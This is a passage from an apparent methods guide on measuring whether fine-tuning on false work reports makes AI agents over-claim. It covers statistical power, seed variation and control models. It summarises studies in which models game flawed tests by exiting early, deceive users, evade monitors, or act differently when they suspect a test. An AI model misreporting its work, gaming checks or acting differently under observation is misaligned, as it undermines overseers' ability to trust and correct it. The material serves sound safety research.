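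When both models answer each task once, the exact McNemar test is another option. It uses only the discordant tasks, on which one model over-claims and the other does not. Under the assumptions of the invented experiment, 100 unrelated tasks with one answer each would give these results on average:

| | Accurate-arm model over-claims | Accurate-arm model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-claiming-arm model over-claims** | 19 | 21 |
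| **Over-claiming-arm model does not** | 11 | 49 |

The 68 tasks on which the models agree do not show which one over-claims more. If the models were equally likely to over-claim, each of the 32 tasks on which they disagree would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11, in either direction, would then be 0.11, so a researcher could not claim a difference from these results. This is unsurprising because the design needs 244 tasks for 80% power, and only 100 were used.

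The test also requires at least six discordant tasks to reach significance at the 5% level, because even if the same model over-claims in all of five discordant tasks, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. If over-claims are so rare that the models will probably disagree on only three or four tasks, no result can be significant, and the experimenter should use more tasks or harder ones.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks and an approximation otherwise. Neither suits the invented experiment's main test, because both assume that each task has one answer and that the tasks are unrelated.

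### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The experimenter needs values for $\omega^2$, $\sigma_O^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\rho$ before she can choose the number of tasks. All four depend on how the two trained models behave, so she cannot estimate them from the base model alone. She therefore trains one pilot model on each dataset and has each model attempt 100 development tasks five times per task, with ten tasks from each of the ten development families.

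She first estimates how much answers to the same task vary. If a model over-claims in three of five attempts at a task, the variance estimate for that task is 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30. The factor 5/4 is there because, with only five attempts, 0.6 × 0.4 alone tends to be too low. She then averages these estimates over all tasks to get $\sigma_O^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$.

Next she calculates the difference between the two models' rates on each task and the variance of these differences. This figure still includes noise from the answers, which she subtracts. If the variance is 0.11 and the answer-level variances are 0.14 and 0.11, then

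$$\omega^2 = 0.11 - \frac{0.14}{5} - \frac{0.11}{5} = 0.06.$$

If she forgot the subtraction, she would conclude that even unlimited answers required 87 tasks, when the correct minimum is 48.

To estimate the intraclass correlation, she compares two quantities from a standard analysis of variance. $M_W$ is the variance of the task-level differences within families, and $M_B$ is ten times the variance of the family averages. For families of $m$ tasks,

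$$\rho = \frac{M_B - M_W}{M_B + (m-1)M_W}.$$

With $M_W = 0.088$ and $M_B = 0.308$, this gives 0.22/1.10 = 0.2.

Ten families are too few to estimate this correlation well. In the example, its standard error is about 0.11. If the true value were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7 and the experimenter would need about 320 tasks instead of 242. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. In tests on maths problems, he used pilots to predict the ratio of a design's standard deviation to that of a design with one problem per template. The predictions were between 38% too low and 20% too high with six sources, and between 11% too low and 16% too high with 15. She can add five development families or plan for a less favourable value such as 0.3.

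The $\delta$ in the formula is the smallest difference that matters to her, which is ten points in her calculation. She can't get this from the pilot, and she should not use the pilot's delta in its place. With 100 tasks in ten families, the pilot's delta has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a true delta of ten could easily appear as 5 or 15. She would plan for about 967 tasks if she used 5 points and about 107 if she used 15.

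## How many training runs are needed

With 250 tasks, the experimenter can compare two particular models, but a claim about the two datasets must also account for variation between training runs. If she trains one model on each dataset and finds a gap in over-claiming, the gap could come from the datasets or from random variation between the two runs.

Ignoring this luck makes false alarms common. Suppose the datasets have the same effect on average, but over-claiming rates vary between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of four points. The true gap between one model trained on each dataset then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. If the experimenter considers only her task-related standard error of 3.5 points, she will claim a difference whenever the measured gap exceeds 6.9 points, which will happen about 30% of the time instead of 5%. Adding enough tasks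 to reduce that standard error to one point would make the problem worse, because she would then claim a difference 73% of the time. In most of these cases the two models would in fact differ, but because of variation between runs rather than the datasets.

Single runs also miss real differences. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparisons with one run per arm missed three in four real improvements and reported a false one about one time in ten.

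### How much models differ between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled. This share varied most between seeds for a Llama model after four passes through one dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

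That is the widest spread among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. Part of it also comes from sampling the answers at temperature 0.7. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every combination, so the main result did not depend on the seed. Smaller effects were less certain. On average, the Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

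Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They judged this variation to be about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points expected from a test of this size. Every effect they had measured on accuracy was smaller than the 7.7-point range between the seeds, and they abandoned five conclusions they had already written. They kept one 6.9-point effect of the training recipe because they could estimate it across 15 separately trained models.

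Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. That standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores may not be normally distributed, since two were nearly equal and one was far lower. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so an occasional training failure may explain its score better than ordinary variation between runs does.

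Other measures barely differed between the same three models. All three reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The experimenter therefore can't assume that a figure for accuracy holds for over-claims.

The training method also affects how much results vary between seeds. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a model with 60 million parameters to write database queries, using three seeds per method. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points when training updated all the parameters, and 6.3 points with the smallest version of LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. *AQLoRA* (2026) tested larger models on commonsense questions, and the standard deviation for one model was only about 0.25 points. On another model, though, one method led by 1.1 points with a single seed but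 by only 0.3 points over three seeds.

Research on emergent misalignment offers few direct estimates of how many training runs are needed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the averages. EMERGE trains each model once on each dataset. In a critique of such research in *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should justify their number of runs by the size of the effect they claim.

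Some evidence suggests that variation between runs is a modest problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which are rules for changing the size of the training steps. They looked for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned and fit the training data at least as well. The largest alignment gap in such pairs shrank as they scored more answers, so some of the apparent variation between runs was noise in the evaluation. However, they varied the schedule rather than the seed.

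*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases in models trained with three seeds per setting, and found that the seed mattered much less than the choice of base model. This is only partly reassuring, because both arms of the over-claiming experiment start from the same base model, so the relevant comparison is between the seed's effect and the dataset's.

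### Variation from runs and from tasks

Let $S$ be the number of training runs per arm and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the over-claim rate between runs. If every model attempts the same tasks, the variance of the measured delta is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\tau^2}{S} + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{tasks}}^2.$$

The factor of two accounts for variation between runs in both arms. More runs reduce the first term but not the second, because testing a hundred models on the same 25 families still measures the datasets' effect on those families only.

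For the invented experiment, the experimenter assumes that $\tau$ is 4 points and uses the task-related standard error of 3.5 points. With three runs per arm, the standard error of delta is $\sqrt{32/3 + 12.25}$, or 4.8 points.

| Runs per arm | Standard error of delta | Minimum detectable difference, run variation known | Minimum detectable difference, run variation estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
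| 1 | 6.7 points | 19 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 5.3 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 3 | 4.8 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 12 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Unlimited | 3.5 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The last column allows for $\tau$ being unknown. When a researcher estimates $\tau$ from a few runs, the estimate may be much too low, so she has to require a larger gap before claiming a difference. The multiplier of 2.80 rises to about 3.0 with three runs per arm and 3.4 with two. With one run per arm, she can't estimate $\tau$, because a single run doesn't show how much runs within an arm vary.

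The gain from adding training runs is large from one to three but small from five to ten. Even with ten runs per arm, the researcher cannot detect the ten-point difference she cares about. Her 250 tasks were just enough to detect it when she treated the two models as fixed, so they left no margin for the additional error from variation between training runs.

Her value for $\tau$ is a guess based on other people's experiments. Five runs in each arm would let her check it roughly. If she estimated $\tau$ at 4 points from the ten models, the 95% interval would run from about 2.7 to 7.7 points.

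### Does a shared seed remove the randomness?

Domingues and colleagues argue that training randomness cannot explain a difference between a model in EMERGE and its matched control, because the two share a seed. If this were right, one training run on each dataset would be enough.

With a shared seed, both models start with the same adapter parameters and, if the datasets match item by item, see the examples in the same order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that starting parameters and data order contributed about equally to the variation between runs, so it is useful to fix both. If a particular order raises over-claiming by three points regardless of what the reports contain, the increase cancels out of delta.

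But the seed can also affect the two arms differently. An order that puts the clearest false claims last might strengthen the habit in one arm and have no effect in the other. To separate the two effects, write the over-claim rate of the model trained with seed $s$ in arm $a$ as $\mu_a + g_s + h_{a,s}$. Here $\mu_a$ is the arm's average over all seeds, $g_s$ is the part of the seed's effect that both arms share, and $h_{a,s}$ is the part specific to one arm. The difference within a pair is then

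$$R_{O,s} - R_{A,s} = \Delta_{\text{recipe}} + (h_{O,s} - h_{A,s}).$$

Subtraction removes $g_s$. A single pair gives only the sum on the right, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the data in general and how much from this seed's interaction with the data.

Small changes can make training runs diverge even when the seed is the same. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although the effect fell off quickly for changes made later. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ at a sensitive point changed 16.2% of a model's benchmark answers 200 steps later, while its average prediction error hardly changed. That experiment was on pre-training rather than fine-tuning, but using a different set of 2,000 reports is a far larger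 change than either paper made.

The benefit of sharing seeds depends on the correlation $r$ between the two arms' rates across seeds, because the run term becomes $2\tau^2(1-r)/S$. With one run per arm, the minimum detectable difference would be 10 points if $r$ were 1, about 15 if it were 0.5, and 19 if it were zero. Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all parameters, over 15 shared seeds. The correlation was −0.36, so pairing by seed widened their interval for the difference. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.74 to 0.19, which includes zero but excludes a strong positive correlation. Their arms differed in training method rather than data, so two matched datasets might give a higher correlation.

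*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) shows that comparing two models on a single shared seed can give a misleading result. Hoque and Hossain fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image from three candidates. With seed 42, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. The improvement disappeared when they repeated both settings with three new seeds, which gave average error rates of 3.97% and 4.03%.

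The change from 2,000 to 2,600 examples varied in direction between seeds. It was −1.4 points with seed 42, and −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points with the new seeds. Training sets of different sizes cannot have the same order, so sharing a seed made the runs less alike here than it would in the over-claiming experiment. Still, the interval for seed 42 accounted only for the choice of test items, so it could not show that the result would disappear with another seed.

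Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out variation between training runs. This omission matters less for EMERGE's overall averages, which combine 104 separately trained models, than for the result of one model on one dataset.

The experimenter uses the same five seeds for both datasets, since this requires no extra runs. Suppose the five pairs of runs give differences of 14, 3, 11, 6 and 16 points. The mean difference is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4. She would have reported a difference of 3 points if she had trained only the second pair, or 16 if she had trained only the fifth.

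### What changing the seed leaves out

Besides the data order and the starting parameters, the seed usually controls dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Repeating a run with the same seed can still produce a different model, because programs on graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *AQLoRA* found a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed, about the same as the 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds.

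Changing the seed also leaves the training text unchanged. The base model drafted the experimenter's reports by random sampling, and she chose the false claims. If she prepared the reports again from the same transcripts, the wording and the false claims would differ, and the delta might too. Training with five seeds on one set of 2,000 pairs measures the effect of those particular pairs. To make a claim about over-claiming reports in general, she should also vary the data.

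She can do this by preparing a new set of matched reports for each seed. The spread between pairs of models then includes variation from both the seed and the reports, although she cannot tell how much comes from each. Checking 10,000 pairs of reports instead of 2,000 may cost more than the training. It would be cheaper to prepare 4,000 pairs and draw 2,000 at random for each seed, using the same transcripts in both arms. Any two draws would share about half their pairs, so the spread would understate the true variation, as it did in the repeated runs by Højmark and colleagues.

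Repeating a run with new seeds measures variation only from the training stages that are repeated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed only in the last stage, starting each time from the same partly trained model, and notes that the resulting spread does not measure the variation of the whole procedure. The over-claiming experiment likewise starts every run from one base model, so extra seeds cannot show whether another base model would respond the same way.

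### Dividing a fixed budget

The best division between runs and tasks depends on their costs. Each family contributes a variance of about 308 squared points to the task term, which is therefore $308/F$ for $F$ families of ten tasks. If a new family costs $c_F$ and an additional run in both arms costs $c_S$, including the testing, the most efficient ratio of runs per arm to families is

$$\frac{S}{F} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{308}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_S}}.$$

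With $\tau$ at 4 points and equal costs, this is 0.32, or about one run per arm for every three families. Suppose the experimenter can pay for 36 units in total, where a unit is either one family or one run in each arm:

| Families | Runs per arm | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 17.9 points |
| 33 | 3 | 12.5 points |
| 27 | 9 | 10.8 points |
| 21 | 15 | 11.5 points |

These figures are calculated as if the variation between runs were known. To detect a difference of ten points, she would need about 43 units, for example 33 families and ten runs per arm. If building a family takes days of skilled work and a training run costs little, she should add runs. If the model is very large and training is the main expense, she should use few runs and add families.

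The experimenter should usually spread her answers over several models before asking one model the same question again. With five runs per arm and one answer per task from each model, she has 1,250 reports per arm and a minimum detectable difference of 12.1 points. If each model answered every task five times, she would have to score 6,250 reports per arm, and the minimum detectable difference would fall only to 11.6 points.

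The researcher fixes the number of runs and the list of seeds in advance, and reports every run. Hoque and Hossain's best model made errors on 3.5% of test items, but three new runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%. If she kept only the best run of one arm, delta would include the same kind of luck. She also can't drop a run just because its rate is unusual. If one training run in three really does fail, as the Greek results might suggest, those failures are part of the recipe's effect.

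### When only one run per arm is affordable

With one training run per dataset, the experimenter can still claim that these two models over-claim at different rates on tasks like hers. She should call any claim about the datasets provisional, and state that her interval accounts for variation across tasks and answers but not across training runs.

A large gap, such as the 78 points in the o3 study by Højmark and colleagues, supports a stronger claim because variation between runs is very unlikely to explain it. A ten-point gap would give the experimenter less confidence. She could estimate $\tau$ by training a smaller model several times, but she would have to assume that the larger model varies between runs by a similar amount.

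*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language-model tutors, trained each condition only once, so it draws no firm conclusions from small differences between adapter sizes. Its main finding is a failure that occurred in 100% of cases at every adapter size and again on 200 new cases. A single unusual run is unlikely to explain this result, partly because each adapter size required its own training run and all of them failed in the same way.

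## Control models and side measurements

Suppose an experimenter finds a delta of ten points. Her two datasets differ only in their reports, but the delta could still have other explanations. Any fine-tuning might disturb a model's reporting, this base model might be unusually easy to influence, or one of the trained models might now have trouble reading its own log. She can test each explanation with a further model or measurement.

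### Any fine-tuning might do the same

Testing the base model needs no extra training and shows how much fine-tuning changed each arm's rate of over-claiming. Suppose the base model over-claims in 30% of its reports on the 250 tasks. The accurate arm also over-claims in 30% and the over-claiming arm in 40%, so training on the over-claiming reports seems to have caused the whole difference between the arms.

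But fine-tuning might affect reporting whatever the examples contain, for instance by weakening the base model's earlier training to follow instructions. To measure this, the experimenter trains the neutral fine-tune with the same settings as both arms. If its over-claim rate is 34%, she compares both arms with that figure:

$$40 - 34 = 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 30 - 34 = -4.$$

Compared with the neutral fine-tune, the over-claiming data raised the over-claiming rate by six points and the accurate data lowered it by four. Fine-tuning itself added four points, so comparing the accurate arm with the base model hid the effect of the accurate reports. If the neutral fine-tune had over-claimed at 40%, the same rate as the over-claiming arm, the over-claiming reports would have added nothing, and the whole difference between the two models would have come from the accurate reports.

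These shifts are smaller than delta and therefore harder to measure. With three training runs per dataset, each shift has a standard error of about 4.8 points if it varies as much as delta does, so a six-point shift could easily be due to chance. Detecting a shift of that size with 80% power would take roughly 15 runs per dataset and 125 task families. On a normal budget, the neutral fine-tune can be used to detect a large effect of fine-tuning itself, but to estimate only roughly how delta divides between the arms.

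It is also hard to find data that teach neither habit. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects and, for comparison, on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary chat requests and answers. The chat data also made the models more truthful about censored subjects, though less so than the honesty data. Without this comparison, readers would have credited the honesty data with the whole improvement.

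Casademunt and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, write new answers to the same chat questions. Training on these answers did not improve honesty, which fell according to the main text but stayed near its original level according to an appendix. If fine-tuning on any answers could undo the censorship, fine-tuning on these should have done so too. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter, perhaps because the original answers came from a Western model. But the comparisons used only ten questions, so this explanation is tentative.

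For her neutral dataset, the experimenter reuses her 2,000 transcripts but ends each one with a request to summarise what the user wanted. The base model writes the summaries, which leave out what the agent did. She could also train on the base model's own unedited reports. These contain over-claims, but each token appears about as often as the model already predicts, so the early training updates have no consistent direction. If both neutral datasets gave about 34%, she could trust the figure more.

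A control is also useful when researchers add new data to existing training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a constitution, a written set of rules for its conduct. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that reward cheating. Some runs mixed in constitution questions, which are everyday requests to which one of the rules applies. The control runs mixed in the same number of ordinary chat requests, because any extra requests might have changed the result.

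Models trained with constitution questions cheated 26% and 24% of the time, under two versions of the constitution, on text tasks that invite the model to exploit a stated grading rule. Models trained with chat requests instead cheated 37% of the time under both versions. But on coding tasks, the constitution questions did not reduce cheating compared with the chat requests. The judge for the constitution questions checked whether answers followed the constitution, while the judge for the chat requests checked whether they were helpful, so part of the gap on the text tasks could come from what the judges rewarded.

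### The training environment might do it

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in unrelated situations, including one in which an agent can frame a colleague for misconduct.

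Practice at programming, or reinforcement learning in general, might have caused the misalignment, so the researchers trained control models in a version of the environment with its loopholes closed, using four or five runs per condition. These controls scored lower for misalignment, which suggests that learning to cheat caused the difference.

The researchers first trained some of their models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe this kind of cheating as acceptable. The documents alone raised misalignment on one of the tests, so the researchers also trained controls on them to separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of the documents.

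Some runs in the exploitable environment never learned to cheat, and their misalignment did not rise either. This is weaker evidence than the patched environment provides, because whatever kept those runs from cheating may also have kept them aligned.

A patched environment can also fail as a control if the model learns nothing in it. Jose and Stastny used a training method that compares several answers to the same problem and hardly changes the model when all of them earn the same reward. A model that always fails in the patched version would therefore resemble an untrained one. Researchers can check for this by recording how often the control model earns a reward.

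Khursheed and colleagues used a looser control, ordinary bug-fixing tasks whose tests the model could not edit. They measured lying with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

| Version of the constitution | Before coding training | After ordinary bug fixing | After tasks that reward cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules assigned to the model | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
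| Rules derived from a value | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Lying also rose after training on ordinary coding tasks, and for the second model it rose more than after training on tasks that reward cheating. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed the whole increase to cheating. However, the ordinary tasks differ from the exploitable ones in other ways besides having no loopholes, and each control figure comes from a single training run.

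The invented experiment uses no rewards, and its accurate arm already serves the purpose of the patched environment. If the experimenter used reinforcement learning instead, she might reward reports that impress a grader. Her control would then use the same tasks and a grader that also checks the log. If both models over-claimed equally often, and more often than the base model, the opportunity to earn reward with false reports could not explain the increase.

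### Something else in the data might do it

If false reports cause over-claiming, a model trained on more of them should usually over-claim more. The experimenter can test this by replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the accurate reports with false reports for the same transcripts, which keeps the total amount of data the same. Suppose the over-claim rate is 30% with no false reports and 40% with only false reports. If the effect were proportional to the share of false reports, the three mixed datasets would give rates of 32.5%, 35% and 37.5%. Rates of 41%, 29% and 38% would suggest that much of the difference between 30% and 40% was luck.

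In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a graded design of this kind. They mixed wrong medical advice with ordinary chat data and measured deception on DeceptionBench, which compares a model's beliefs with its answers to the user. They trained the control models on the chat data alone.

| Wrong medical advice, relative to chat data | Llama3.1-8B: deceptive answers | Qwen2.5-7B: deceptive answers |
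|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.94% | 21.67% |
| None (control) | 25.70% | 18.89% |
| 2% | – | 22.78% |
| 5% | 21.11% | 25.00% |
| 10% | 25.99% | 26.11% |
| 20% | 23.46% | 26.26% |
| 30% | 30.56% | – |
| 50% | 26.70% | – |

Qwen's rate rises steadily with the dose, but Llama's does not. Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% wrong advice before it becomes clearly more deceptive, yet at 50% its rate was back near the control's. Qwen's curve is also less certain than it looks. The percentages imply a test of 180 questions, so the rise from 18.89% to 26.26% is 13 more deceptive answers. The standard error of that rise would be about 4.4 points if the two sets of answers were independent.

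Another problem with the design is that the control data contain no special set of medical questions, so the amount of medical text rises with the amount of wrong advice. A different experiment in the same study avoids this by training Llama on correct, slightly wrong and severely wrong versions of each dataset. Deception rose with severity for medical advice (22.16%, 29.38% and 34.46%) and for mathematics (24.00%, 24.29% and 31.07%). For code, the slightly wrong version produced the highest rate (24.67%, 31.61% and 26.79%).

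Intermediate doses show the shape of the curve, but they are an inefficient way to measure delta. If ten training runs are split evenly across five doses, the estimated change from 0% to 100% has a standard error of 3.6 points from variation between runs. Putting five runs at each end instead reduces it to 2.5 points. The experimenter should therefore establish delta first and then perhaps add a single dose of 50%.

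A dose-response curve also does not show which feature of the reports matters. If over-claiming reports were longer than accurate ones, average length would also rise with the dose. To test a suspected feature, researchers can remove it from the reports and repeat the training.

Khursheed and colleagues found that models trained on a constitution were slower to learn to answer harmful requests disguised as maths problems. To test whether the constitution's rule against causing harm explained this, they removed the rule and repeated the training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 58.7% of the disguised requests. The average for models trained with the rule was between 55.0% and 64.3%, compared with 81.9% for a model that had never trained on a constitution. The rule was therefore not what slowed the learning.

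The accurate arm of the invented experiment is the same kind of test, because it removes only the false claims. If the experimenter later suspects another feature, such as a confident tone, she can remove it from the over-claiming reports and see whether the rate stays at 40%.

### Training under a prompt that asks for over-claims

Another control leaves the over-claiming reports unchanged but adds an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Report more work than the log shows." The model can then learn to treat over-claiming as obedience to an unusual request. After training, the experimenter tests the model without the instruction.

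*Inoculation Prompting* shows how selective this method can be. When GPT-4.1 was trained on Spanish answers in capital letters, an instruction to speak Spanish during training led it to answer in English at test time, often still in capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect. The experimenter could use the same approach to test which feature of her data causes over-claiming. If a training instruction to over-claim lowers the over-claiming rate at test time and one to write long reports does not, length is an unlikely cause.

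She also needs a placebo instruction, because any instruction used in training but not in testing makes the two situations less alike. In the insecure-code setting, *Inoculation Prompting* compared an instruction that described the flawed code with a similarly worded one that didn't mention flaws. Only the first reduced misalignment. In the invented experiment, the placebo could be "Report on the work that the log shows." If the rate were 39% after training with the placebo and 33% after training with the request to over-claim, the meaning of the request would probably explain the difference. If both rates were 39%, the test would not support the idea that the model learned from the false claims themselves.

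That second result would not refute the idea, because the method sometimes fails. It prevented misalignment in Jose and Stastny's environment, but they mention another group that found no measurable benefit. One of their prompts also worked unreliably on the models trained on synthetic documents. Even when the method succeeds, the model may still have learned the habit. Models trained on insecure code under such a prompt still gave misaligned answers when a test prompt told them that they write insecure code.

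### This base model might be peculiar

Both arms start from the same base model, so its peculiarities alone cannot create delta, but they can make delta much larger than it would be in another model. For example, the insecure-code effect was consistent in only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models. The experimenter can test for this by fine-tuning a second base model on each dataset separately.

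Itzhak and colleagues used a similar design to find where cognitive biases in language models come from. One test measured belief bias, which occurs when prior beliefs distort judgements about whether an argument is valid. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 after their usual fine-tuning. The models differed in both their pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and their fine-tuning data, so either could have caused the gap.

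The researchers separated these causes by also fine-tuning each model on the other's dataset. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning data. Results from versions of Llama2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets supported this finding.

A strong influence of the base model is compatible with a real effect of the data. Suppose the exchange in the invented experiment gave these over-claim rates:

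| Base model | Over-claiming reports | Accurate reports | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Second | 22% | 13% | 9 points |

Changing the base model shifts the rate by 17 or 18 points, and changing the dataset shifts it by only 9 or 10, yet delta is nearly the same in both rows. If delta had been zero in the second model, the experimenter could have claimed an effect only for the first. A smaller but nonzero delta in the second model would need careful interpretation, because with three runs per arm and independent errors, the difference between the two deltas has a standard error of about 6.8 points. Deltas of 10 and 1, for example, would not clearly differ.

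Which model drafted the reports also matters. The first base model drafted them, so the second trains on text in an unfamiliar style. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty data written by Qwen models generally worked better on those models than data written by Claude. If delta disappears in the second base model, the experimenter should have that model draft its own pairs of reports before concluding that it resists the habit.

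### The model might have become weaker, wordier or more evasive

Fine-tuning can change the over-claim rate by changing something else about the model. The experimenter therefore takes several further measurements of each arm and the neutral fine-tune, mostly from logs and reports she already has. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Measurement | Over-claiming arm | Neutral | Accurate arm |
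|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible work completed | 71% | 72% | 70% |
| Correct answers about what the log shows | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Readable reports | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Refusals | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claims per report | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Claims with a hedge, such as "I believe" | 5% | 9% | 16% |

The first two rows test whether a model has become weaker, and general benchmarks help with this too. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen became more deceptive while its score on school maths problems stayed between 81% and 82%, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. But maths problems do not test whether a model can still follow a long log, so the experimenter asks each model, in a separate conversation, how many invoices the agent opened in a given log. If the over-claiming arm answered correctly only 70% of the time, its false reports could be honest mistakes.

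The share of reports that are readable measures a model's coherence. Without this check, a broken model can look honest, because a garbled report rarely contains a recognisable false claim. After reinforcement learning, one of Khursheed and colleagues' models produced usable answers to only 11% of the text tasks, and they excluded that run from every evaluation.

Refusals can lower the over-claim rate without making the reports more accurate. Suppose the accurate arm refused a quarter of the tasks and over-claimed on 40% of the rest. Its overall rate would be 0.75 × 40% = 30%, as planned, even though the reports it wrote were no more accurate than the other arm's. Casademunt and colleagues scored refusals separately from false answers for a similar reason.

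Longer reports leave more room for both false and true claims. Casademunt and colleagues also had their models continue several kinds of prewritten text, and the kind that led to the longest continuations brought the largest increase in true facts mentioned. The experimenter therefore reports the number of false claims per hundred claims as well as the over-claim rate.

Hedging is the only large difference in the table. The rubric should count a hedged claim such as "I believe I checked all twelve invoices" as an over-claim if the log shows that the agent checked only nine. If the judge let hedged claims pass, delta might reflect more cautious wording instead of more accurate reporting. The experimenter can check this by having people label every hedged claim about the agent's work. If their labels added five points to the accurate arm's over-claiming rate and one point to the other arm's,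 delta would fall from ten points to six.

### Why adjusting for these differences can mislead

If training changed the length of the reports, comparing only reports of similar length or including length in a regression can create a false difference in over-claiming between the models.

Suppose half the tasks are simple and half are complicated. Both arms over-claim on 20% of the simple tasks and 50% of the complicated ones, so each has an overall rate of 35% and delta is zero. The over-claiming arm always writes long reports, while the accurate arm writes them only for complicated tasks. Among long reports, the over-claiming arm's rate is still 35% but the accurate arm's is 50%, so the delta adjusted for report length is −15 points.

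A regression that includes the arm and the report's length gives the same −15 points. Adding the task's difficulty would fix this, but the experimenter can adjust only for differences between tasks that she has thought to measure.

Adjusting for the number of claims can also remove part of the effect she wants to measure. A model that has learned to over-claim may write longer reports because it lists work it never did. Holding the number of claims constant would then subtract some of the over-claiming.

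Comparisons within a subset are still useful for exploring how an effect arises. Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors caught fewer cheating attempts by models trained on a constitution than by the original model. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught both about equally often, so the overall gap came mostly from differences in which tasks the models cheated on. But those 70 tasks may be unusual, and the monitors still missed more of the constitution-trained models' cheating overall.

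The experimenter can safely adjust for anything fixed before training, such as the length of the task instructions or the base model's over-claim rate on each task. She can control report length directly by asking both models for exactly eight statements about their work on every task. If delta is still close to ten points, differences in the number of statements are not needed to explain it. The request itself may affect how often the models over-claim, so she reports this result separately.

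### The models might recognise the test

A model may report its work more carefully when it detects signs of a test. Suppose both arms would over-claim in 40% of ordinary reports, but only the accurate arm identifies some tasks as tests, a quarter of them, and it never over-claims on those. Its measured rate is then 30%, so delta is ten points even though both arms would over-claim equally often in ordinary use.

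If a model writes out its reasoning, a judge can check whether the model suspects it is being tested. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests when the user claimed to be one of its graders. A judge then read the reasoning that preceded the harmful answers and found that in 22% of cases the model had noted that the conversation might be a test. Because the judge read only reasoning that led to harmful answers, this figure does not show how often suspicion led to a refusal. The experimenter should therefore label the reasoning behind both accurate reports and over-claims, in both arms.

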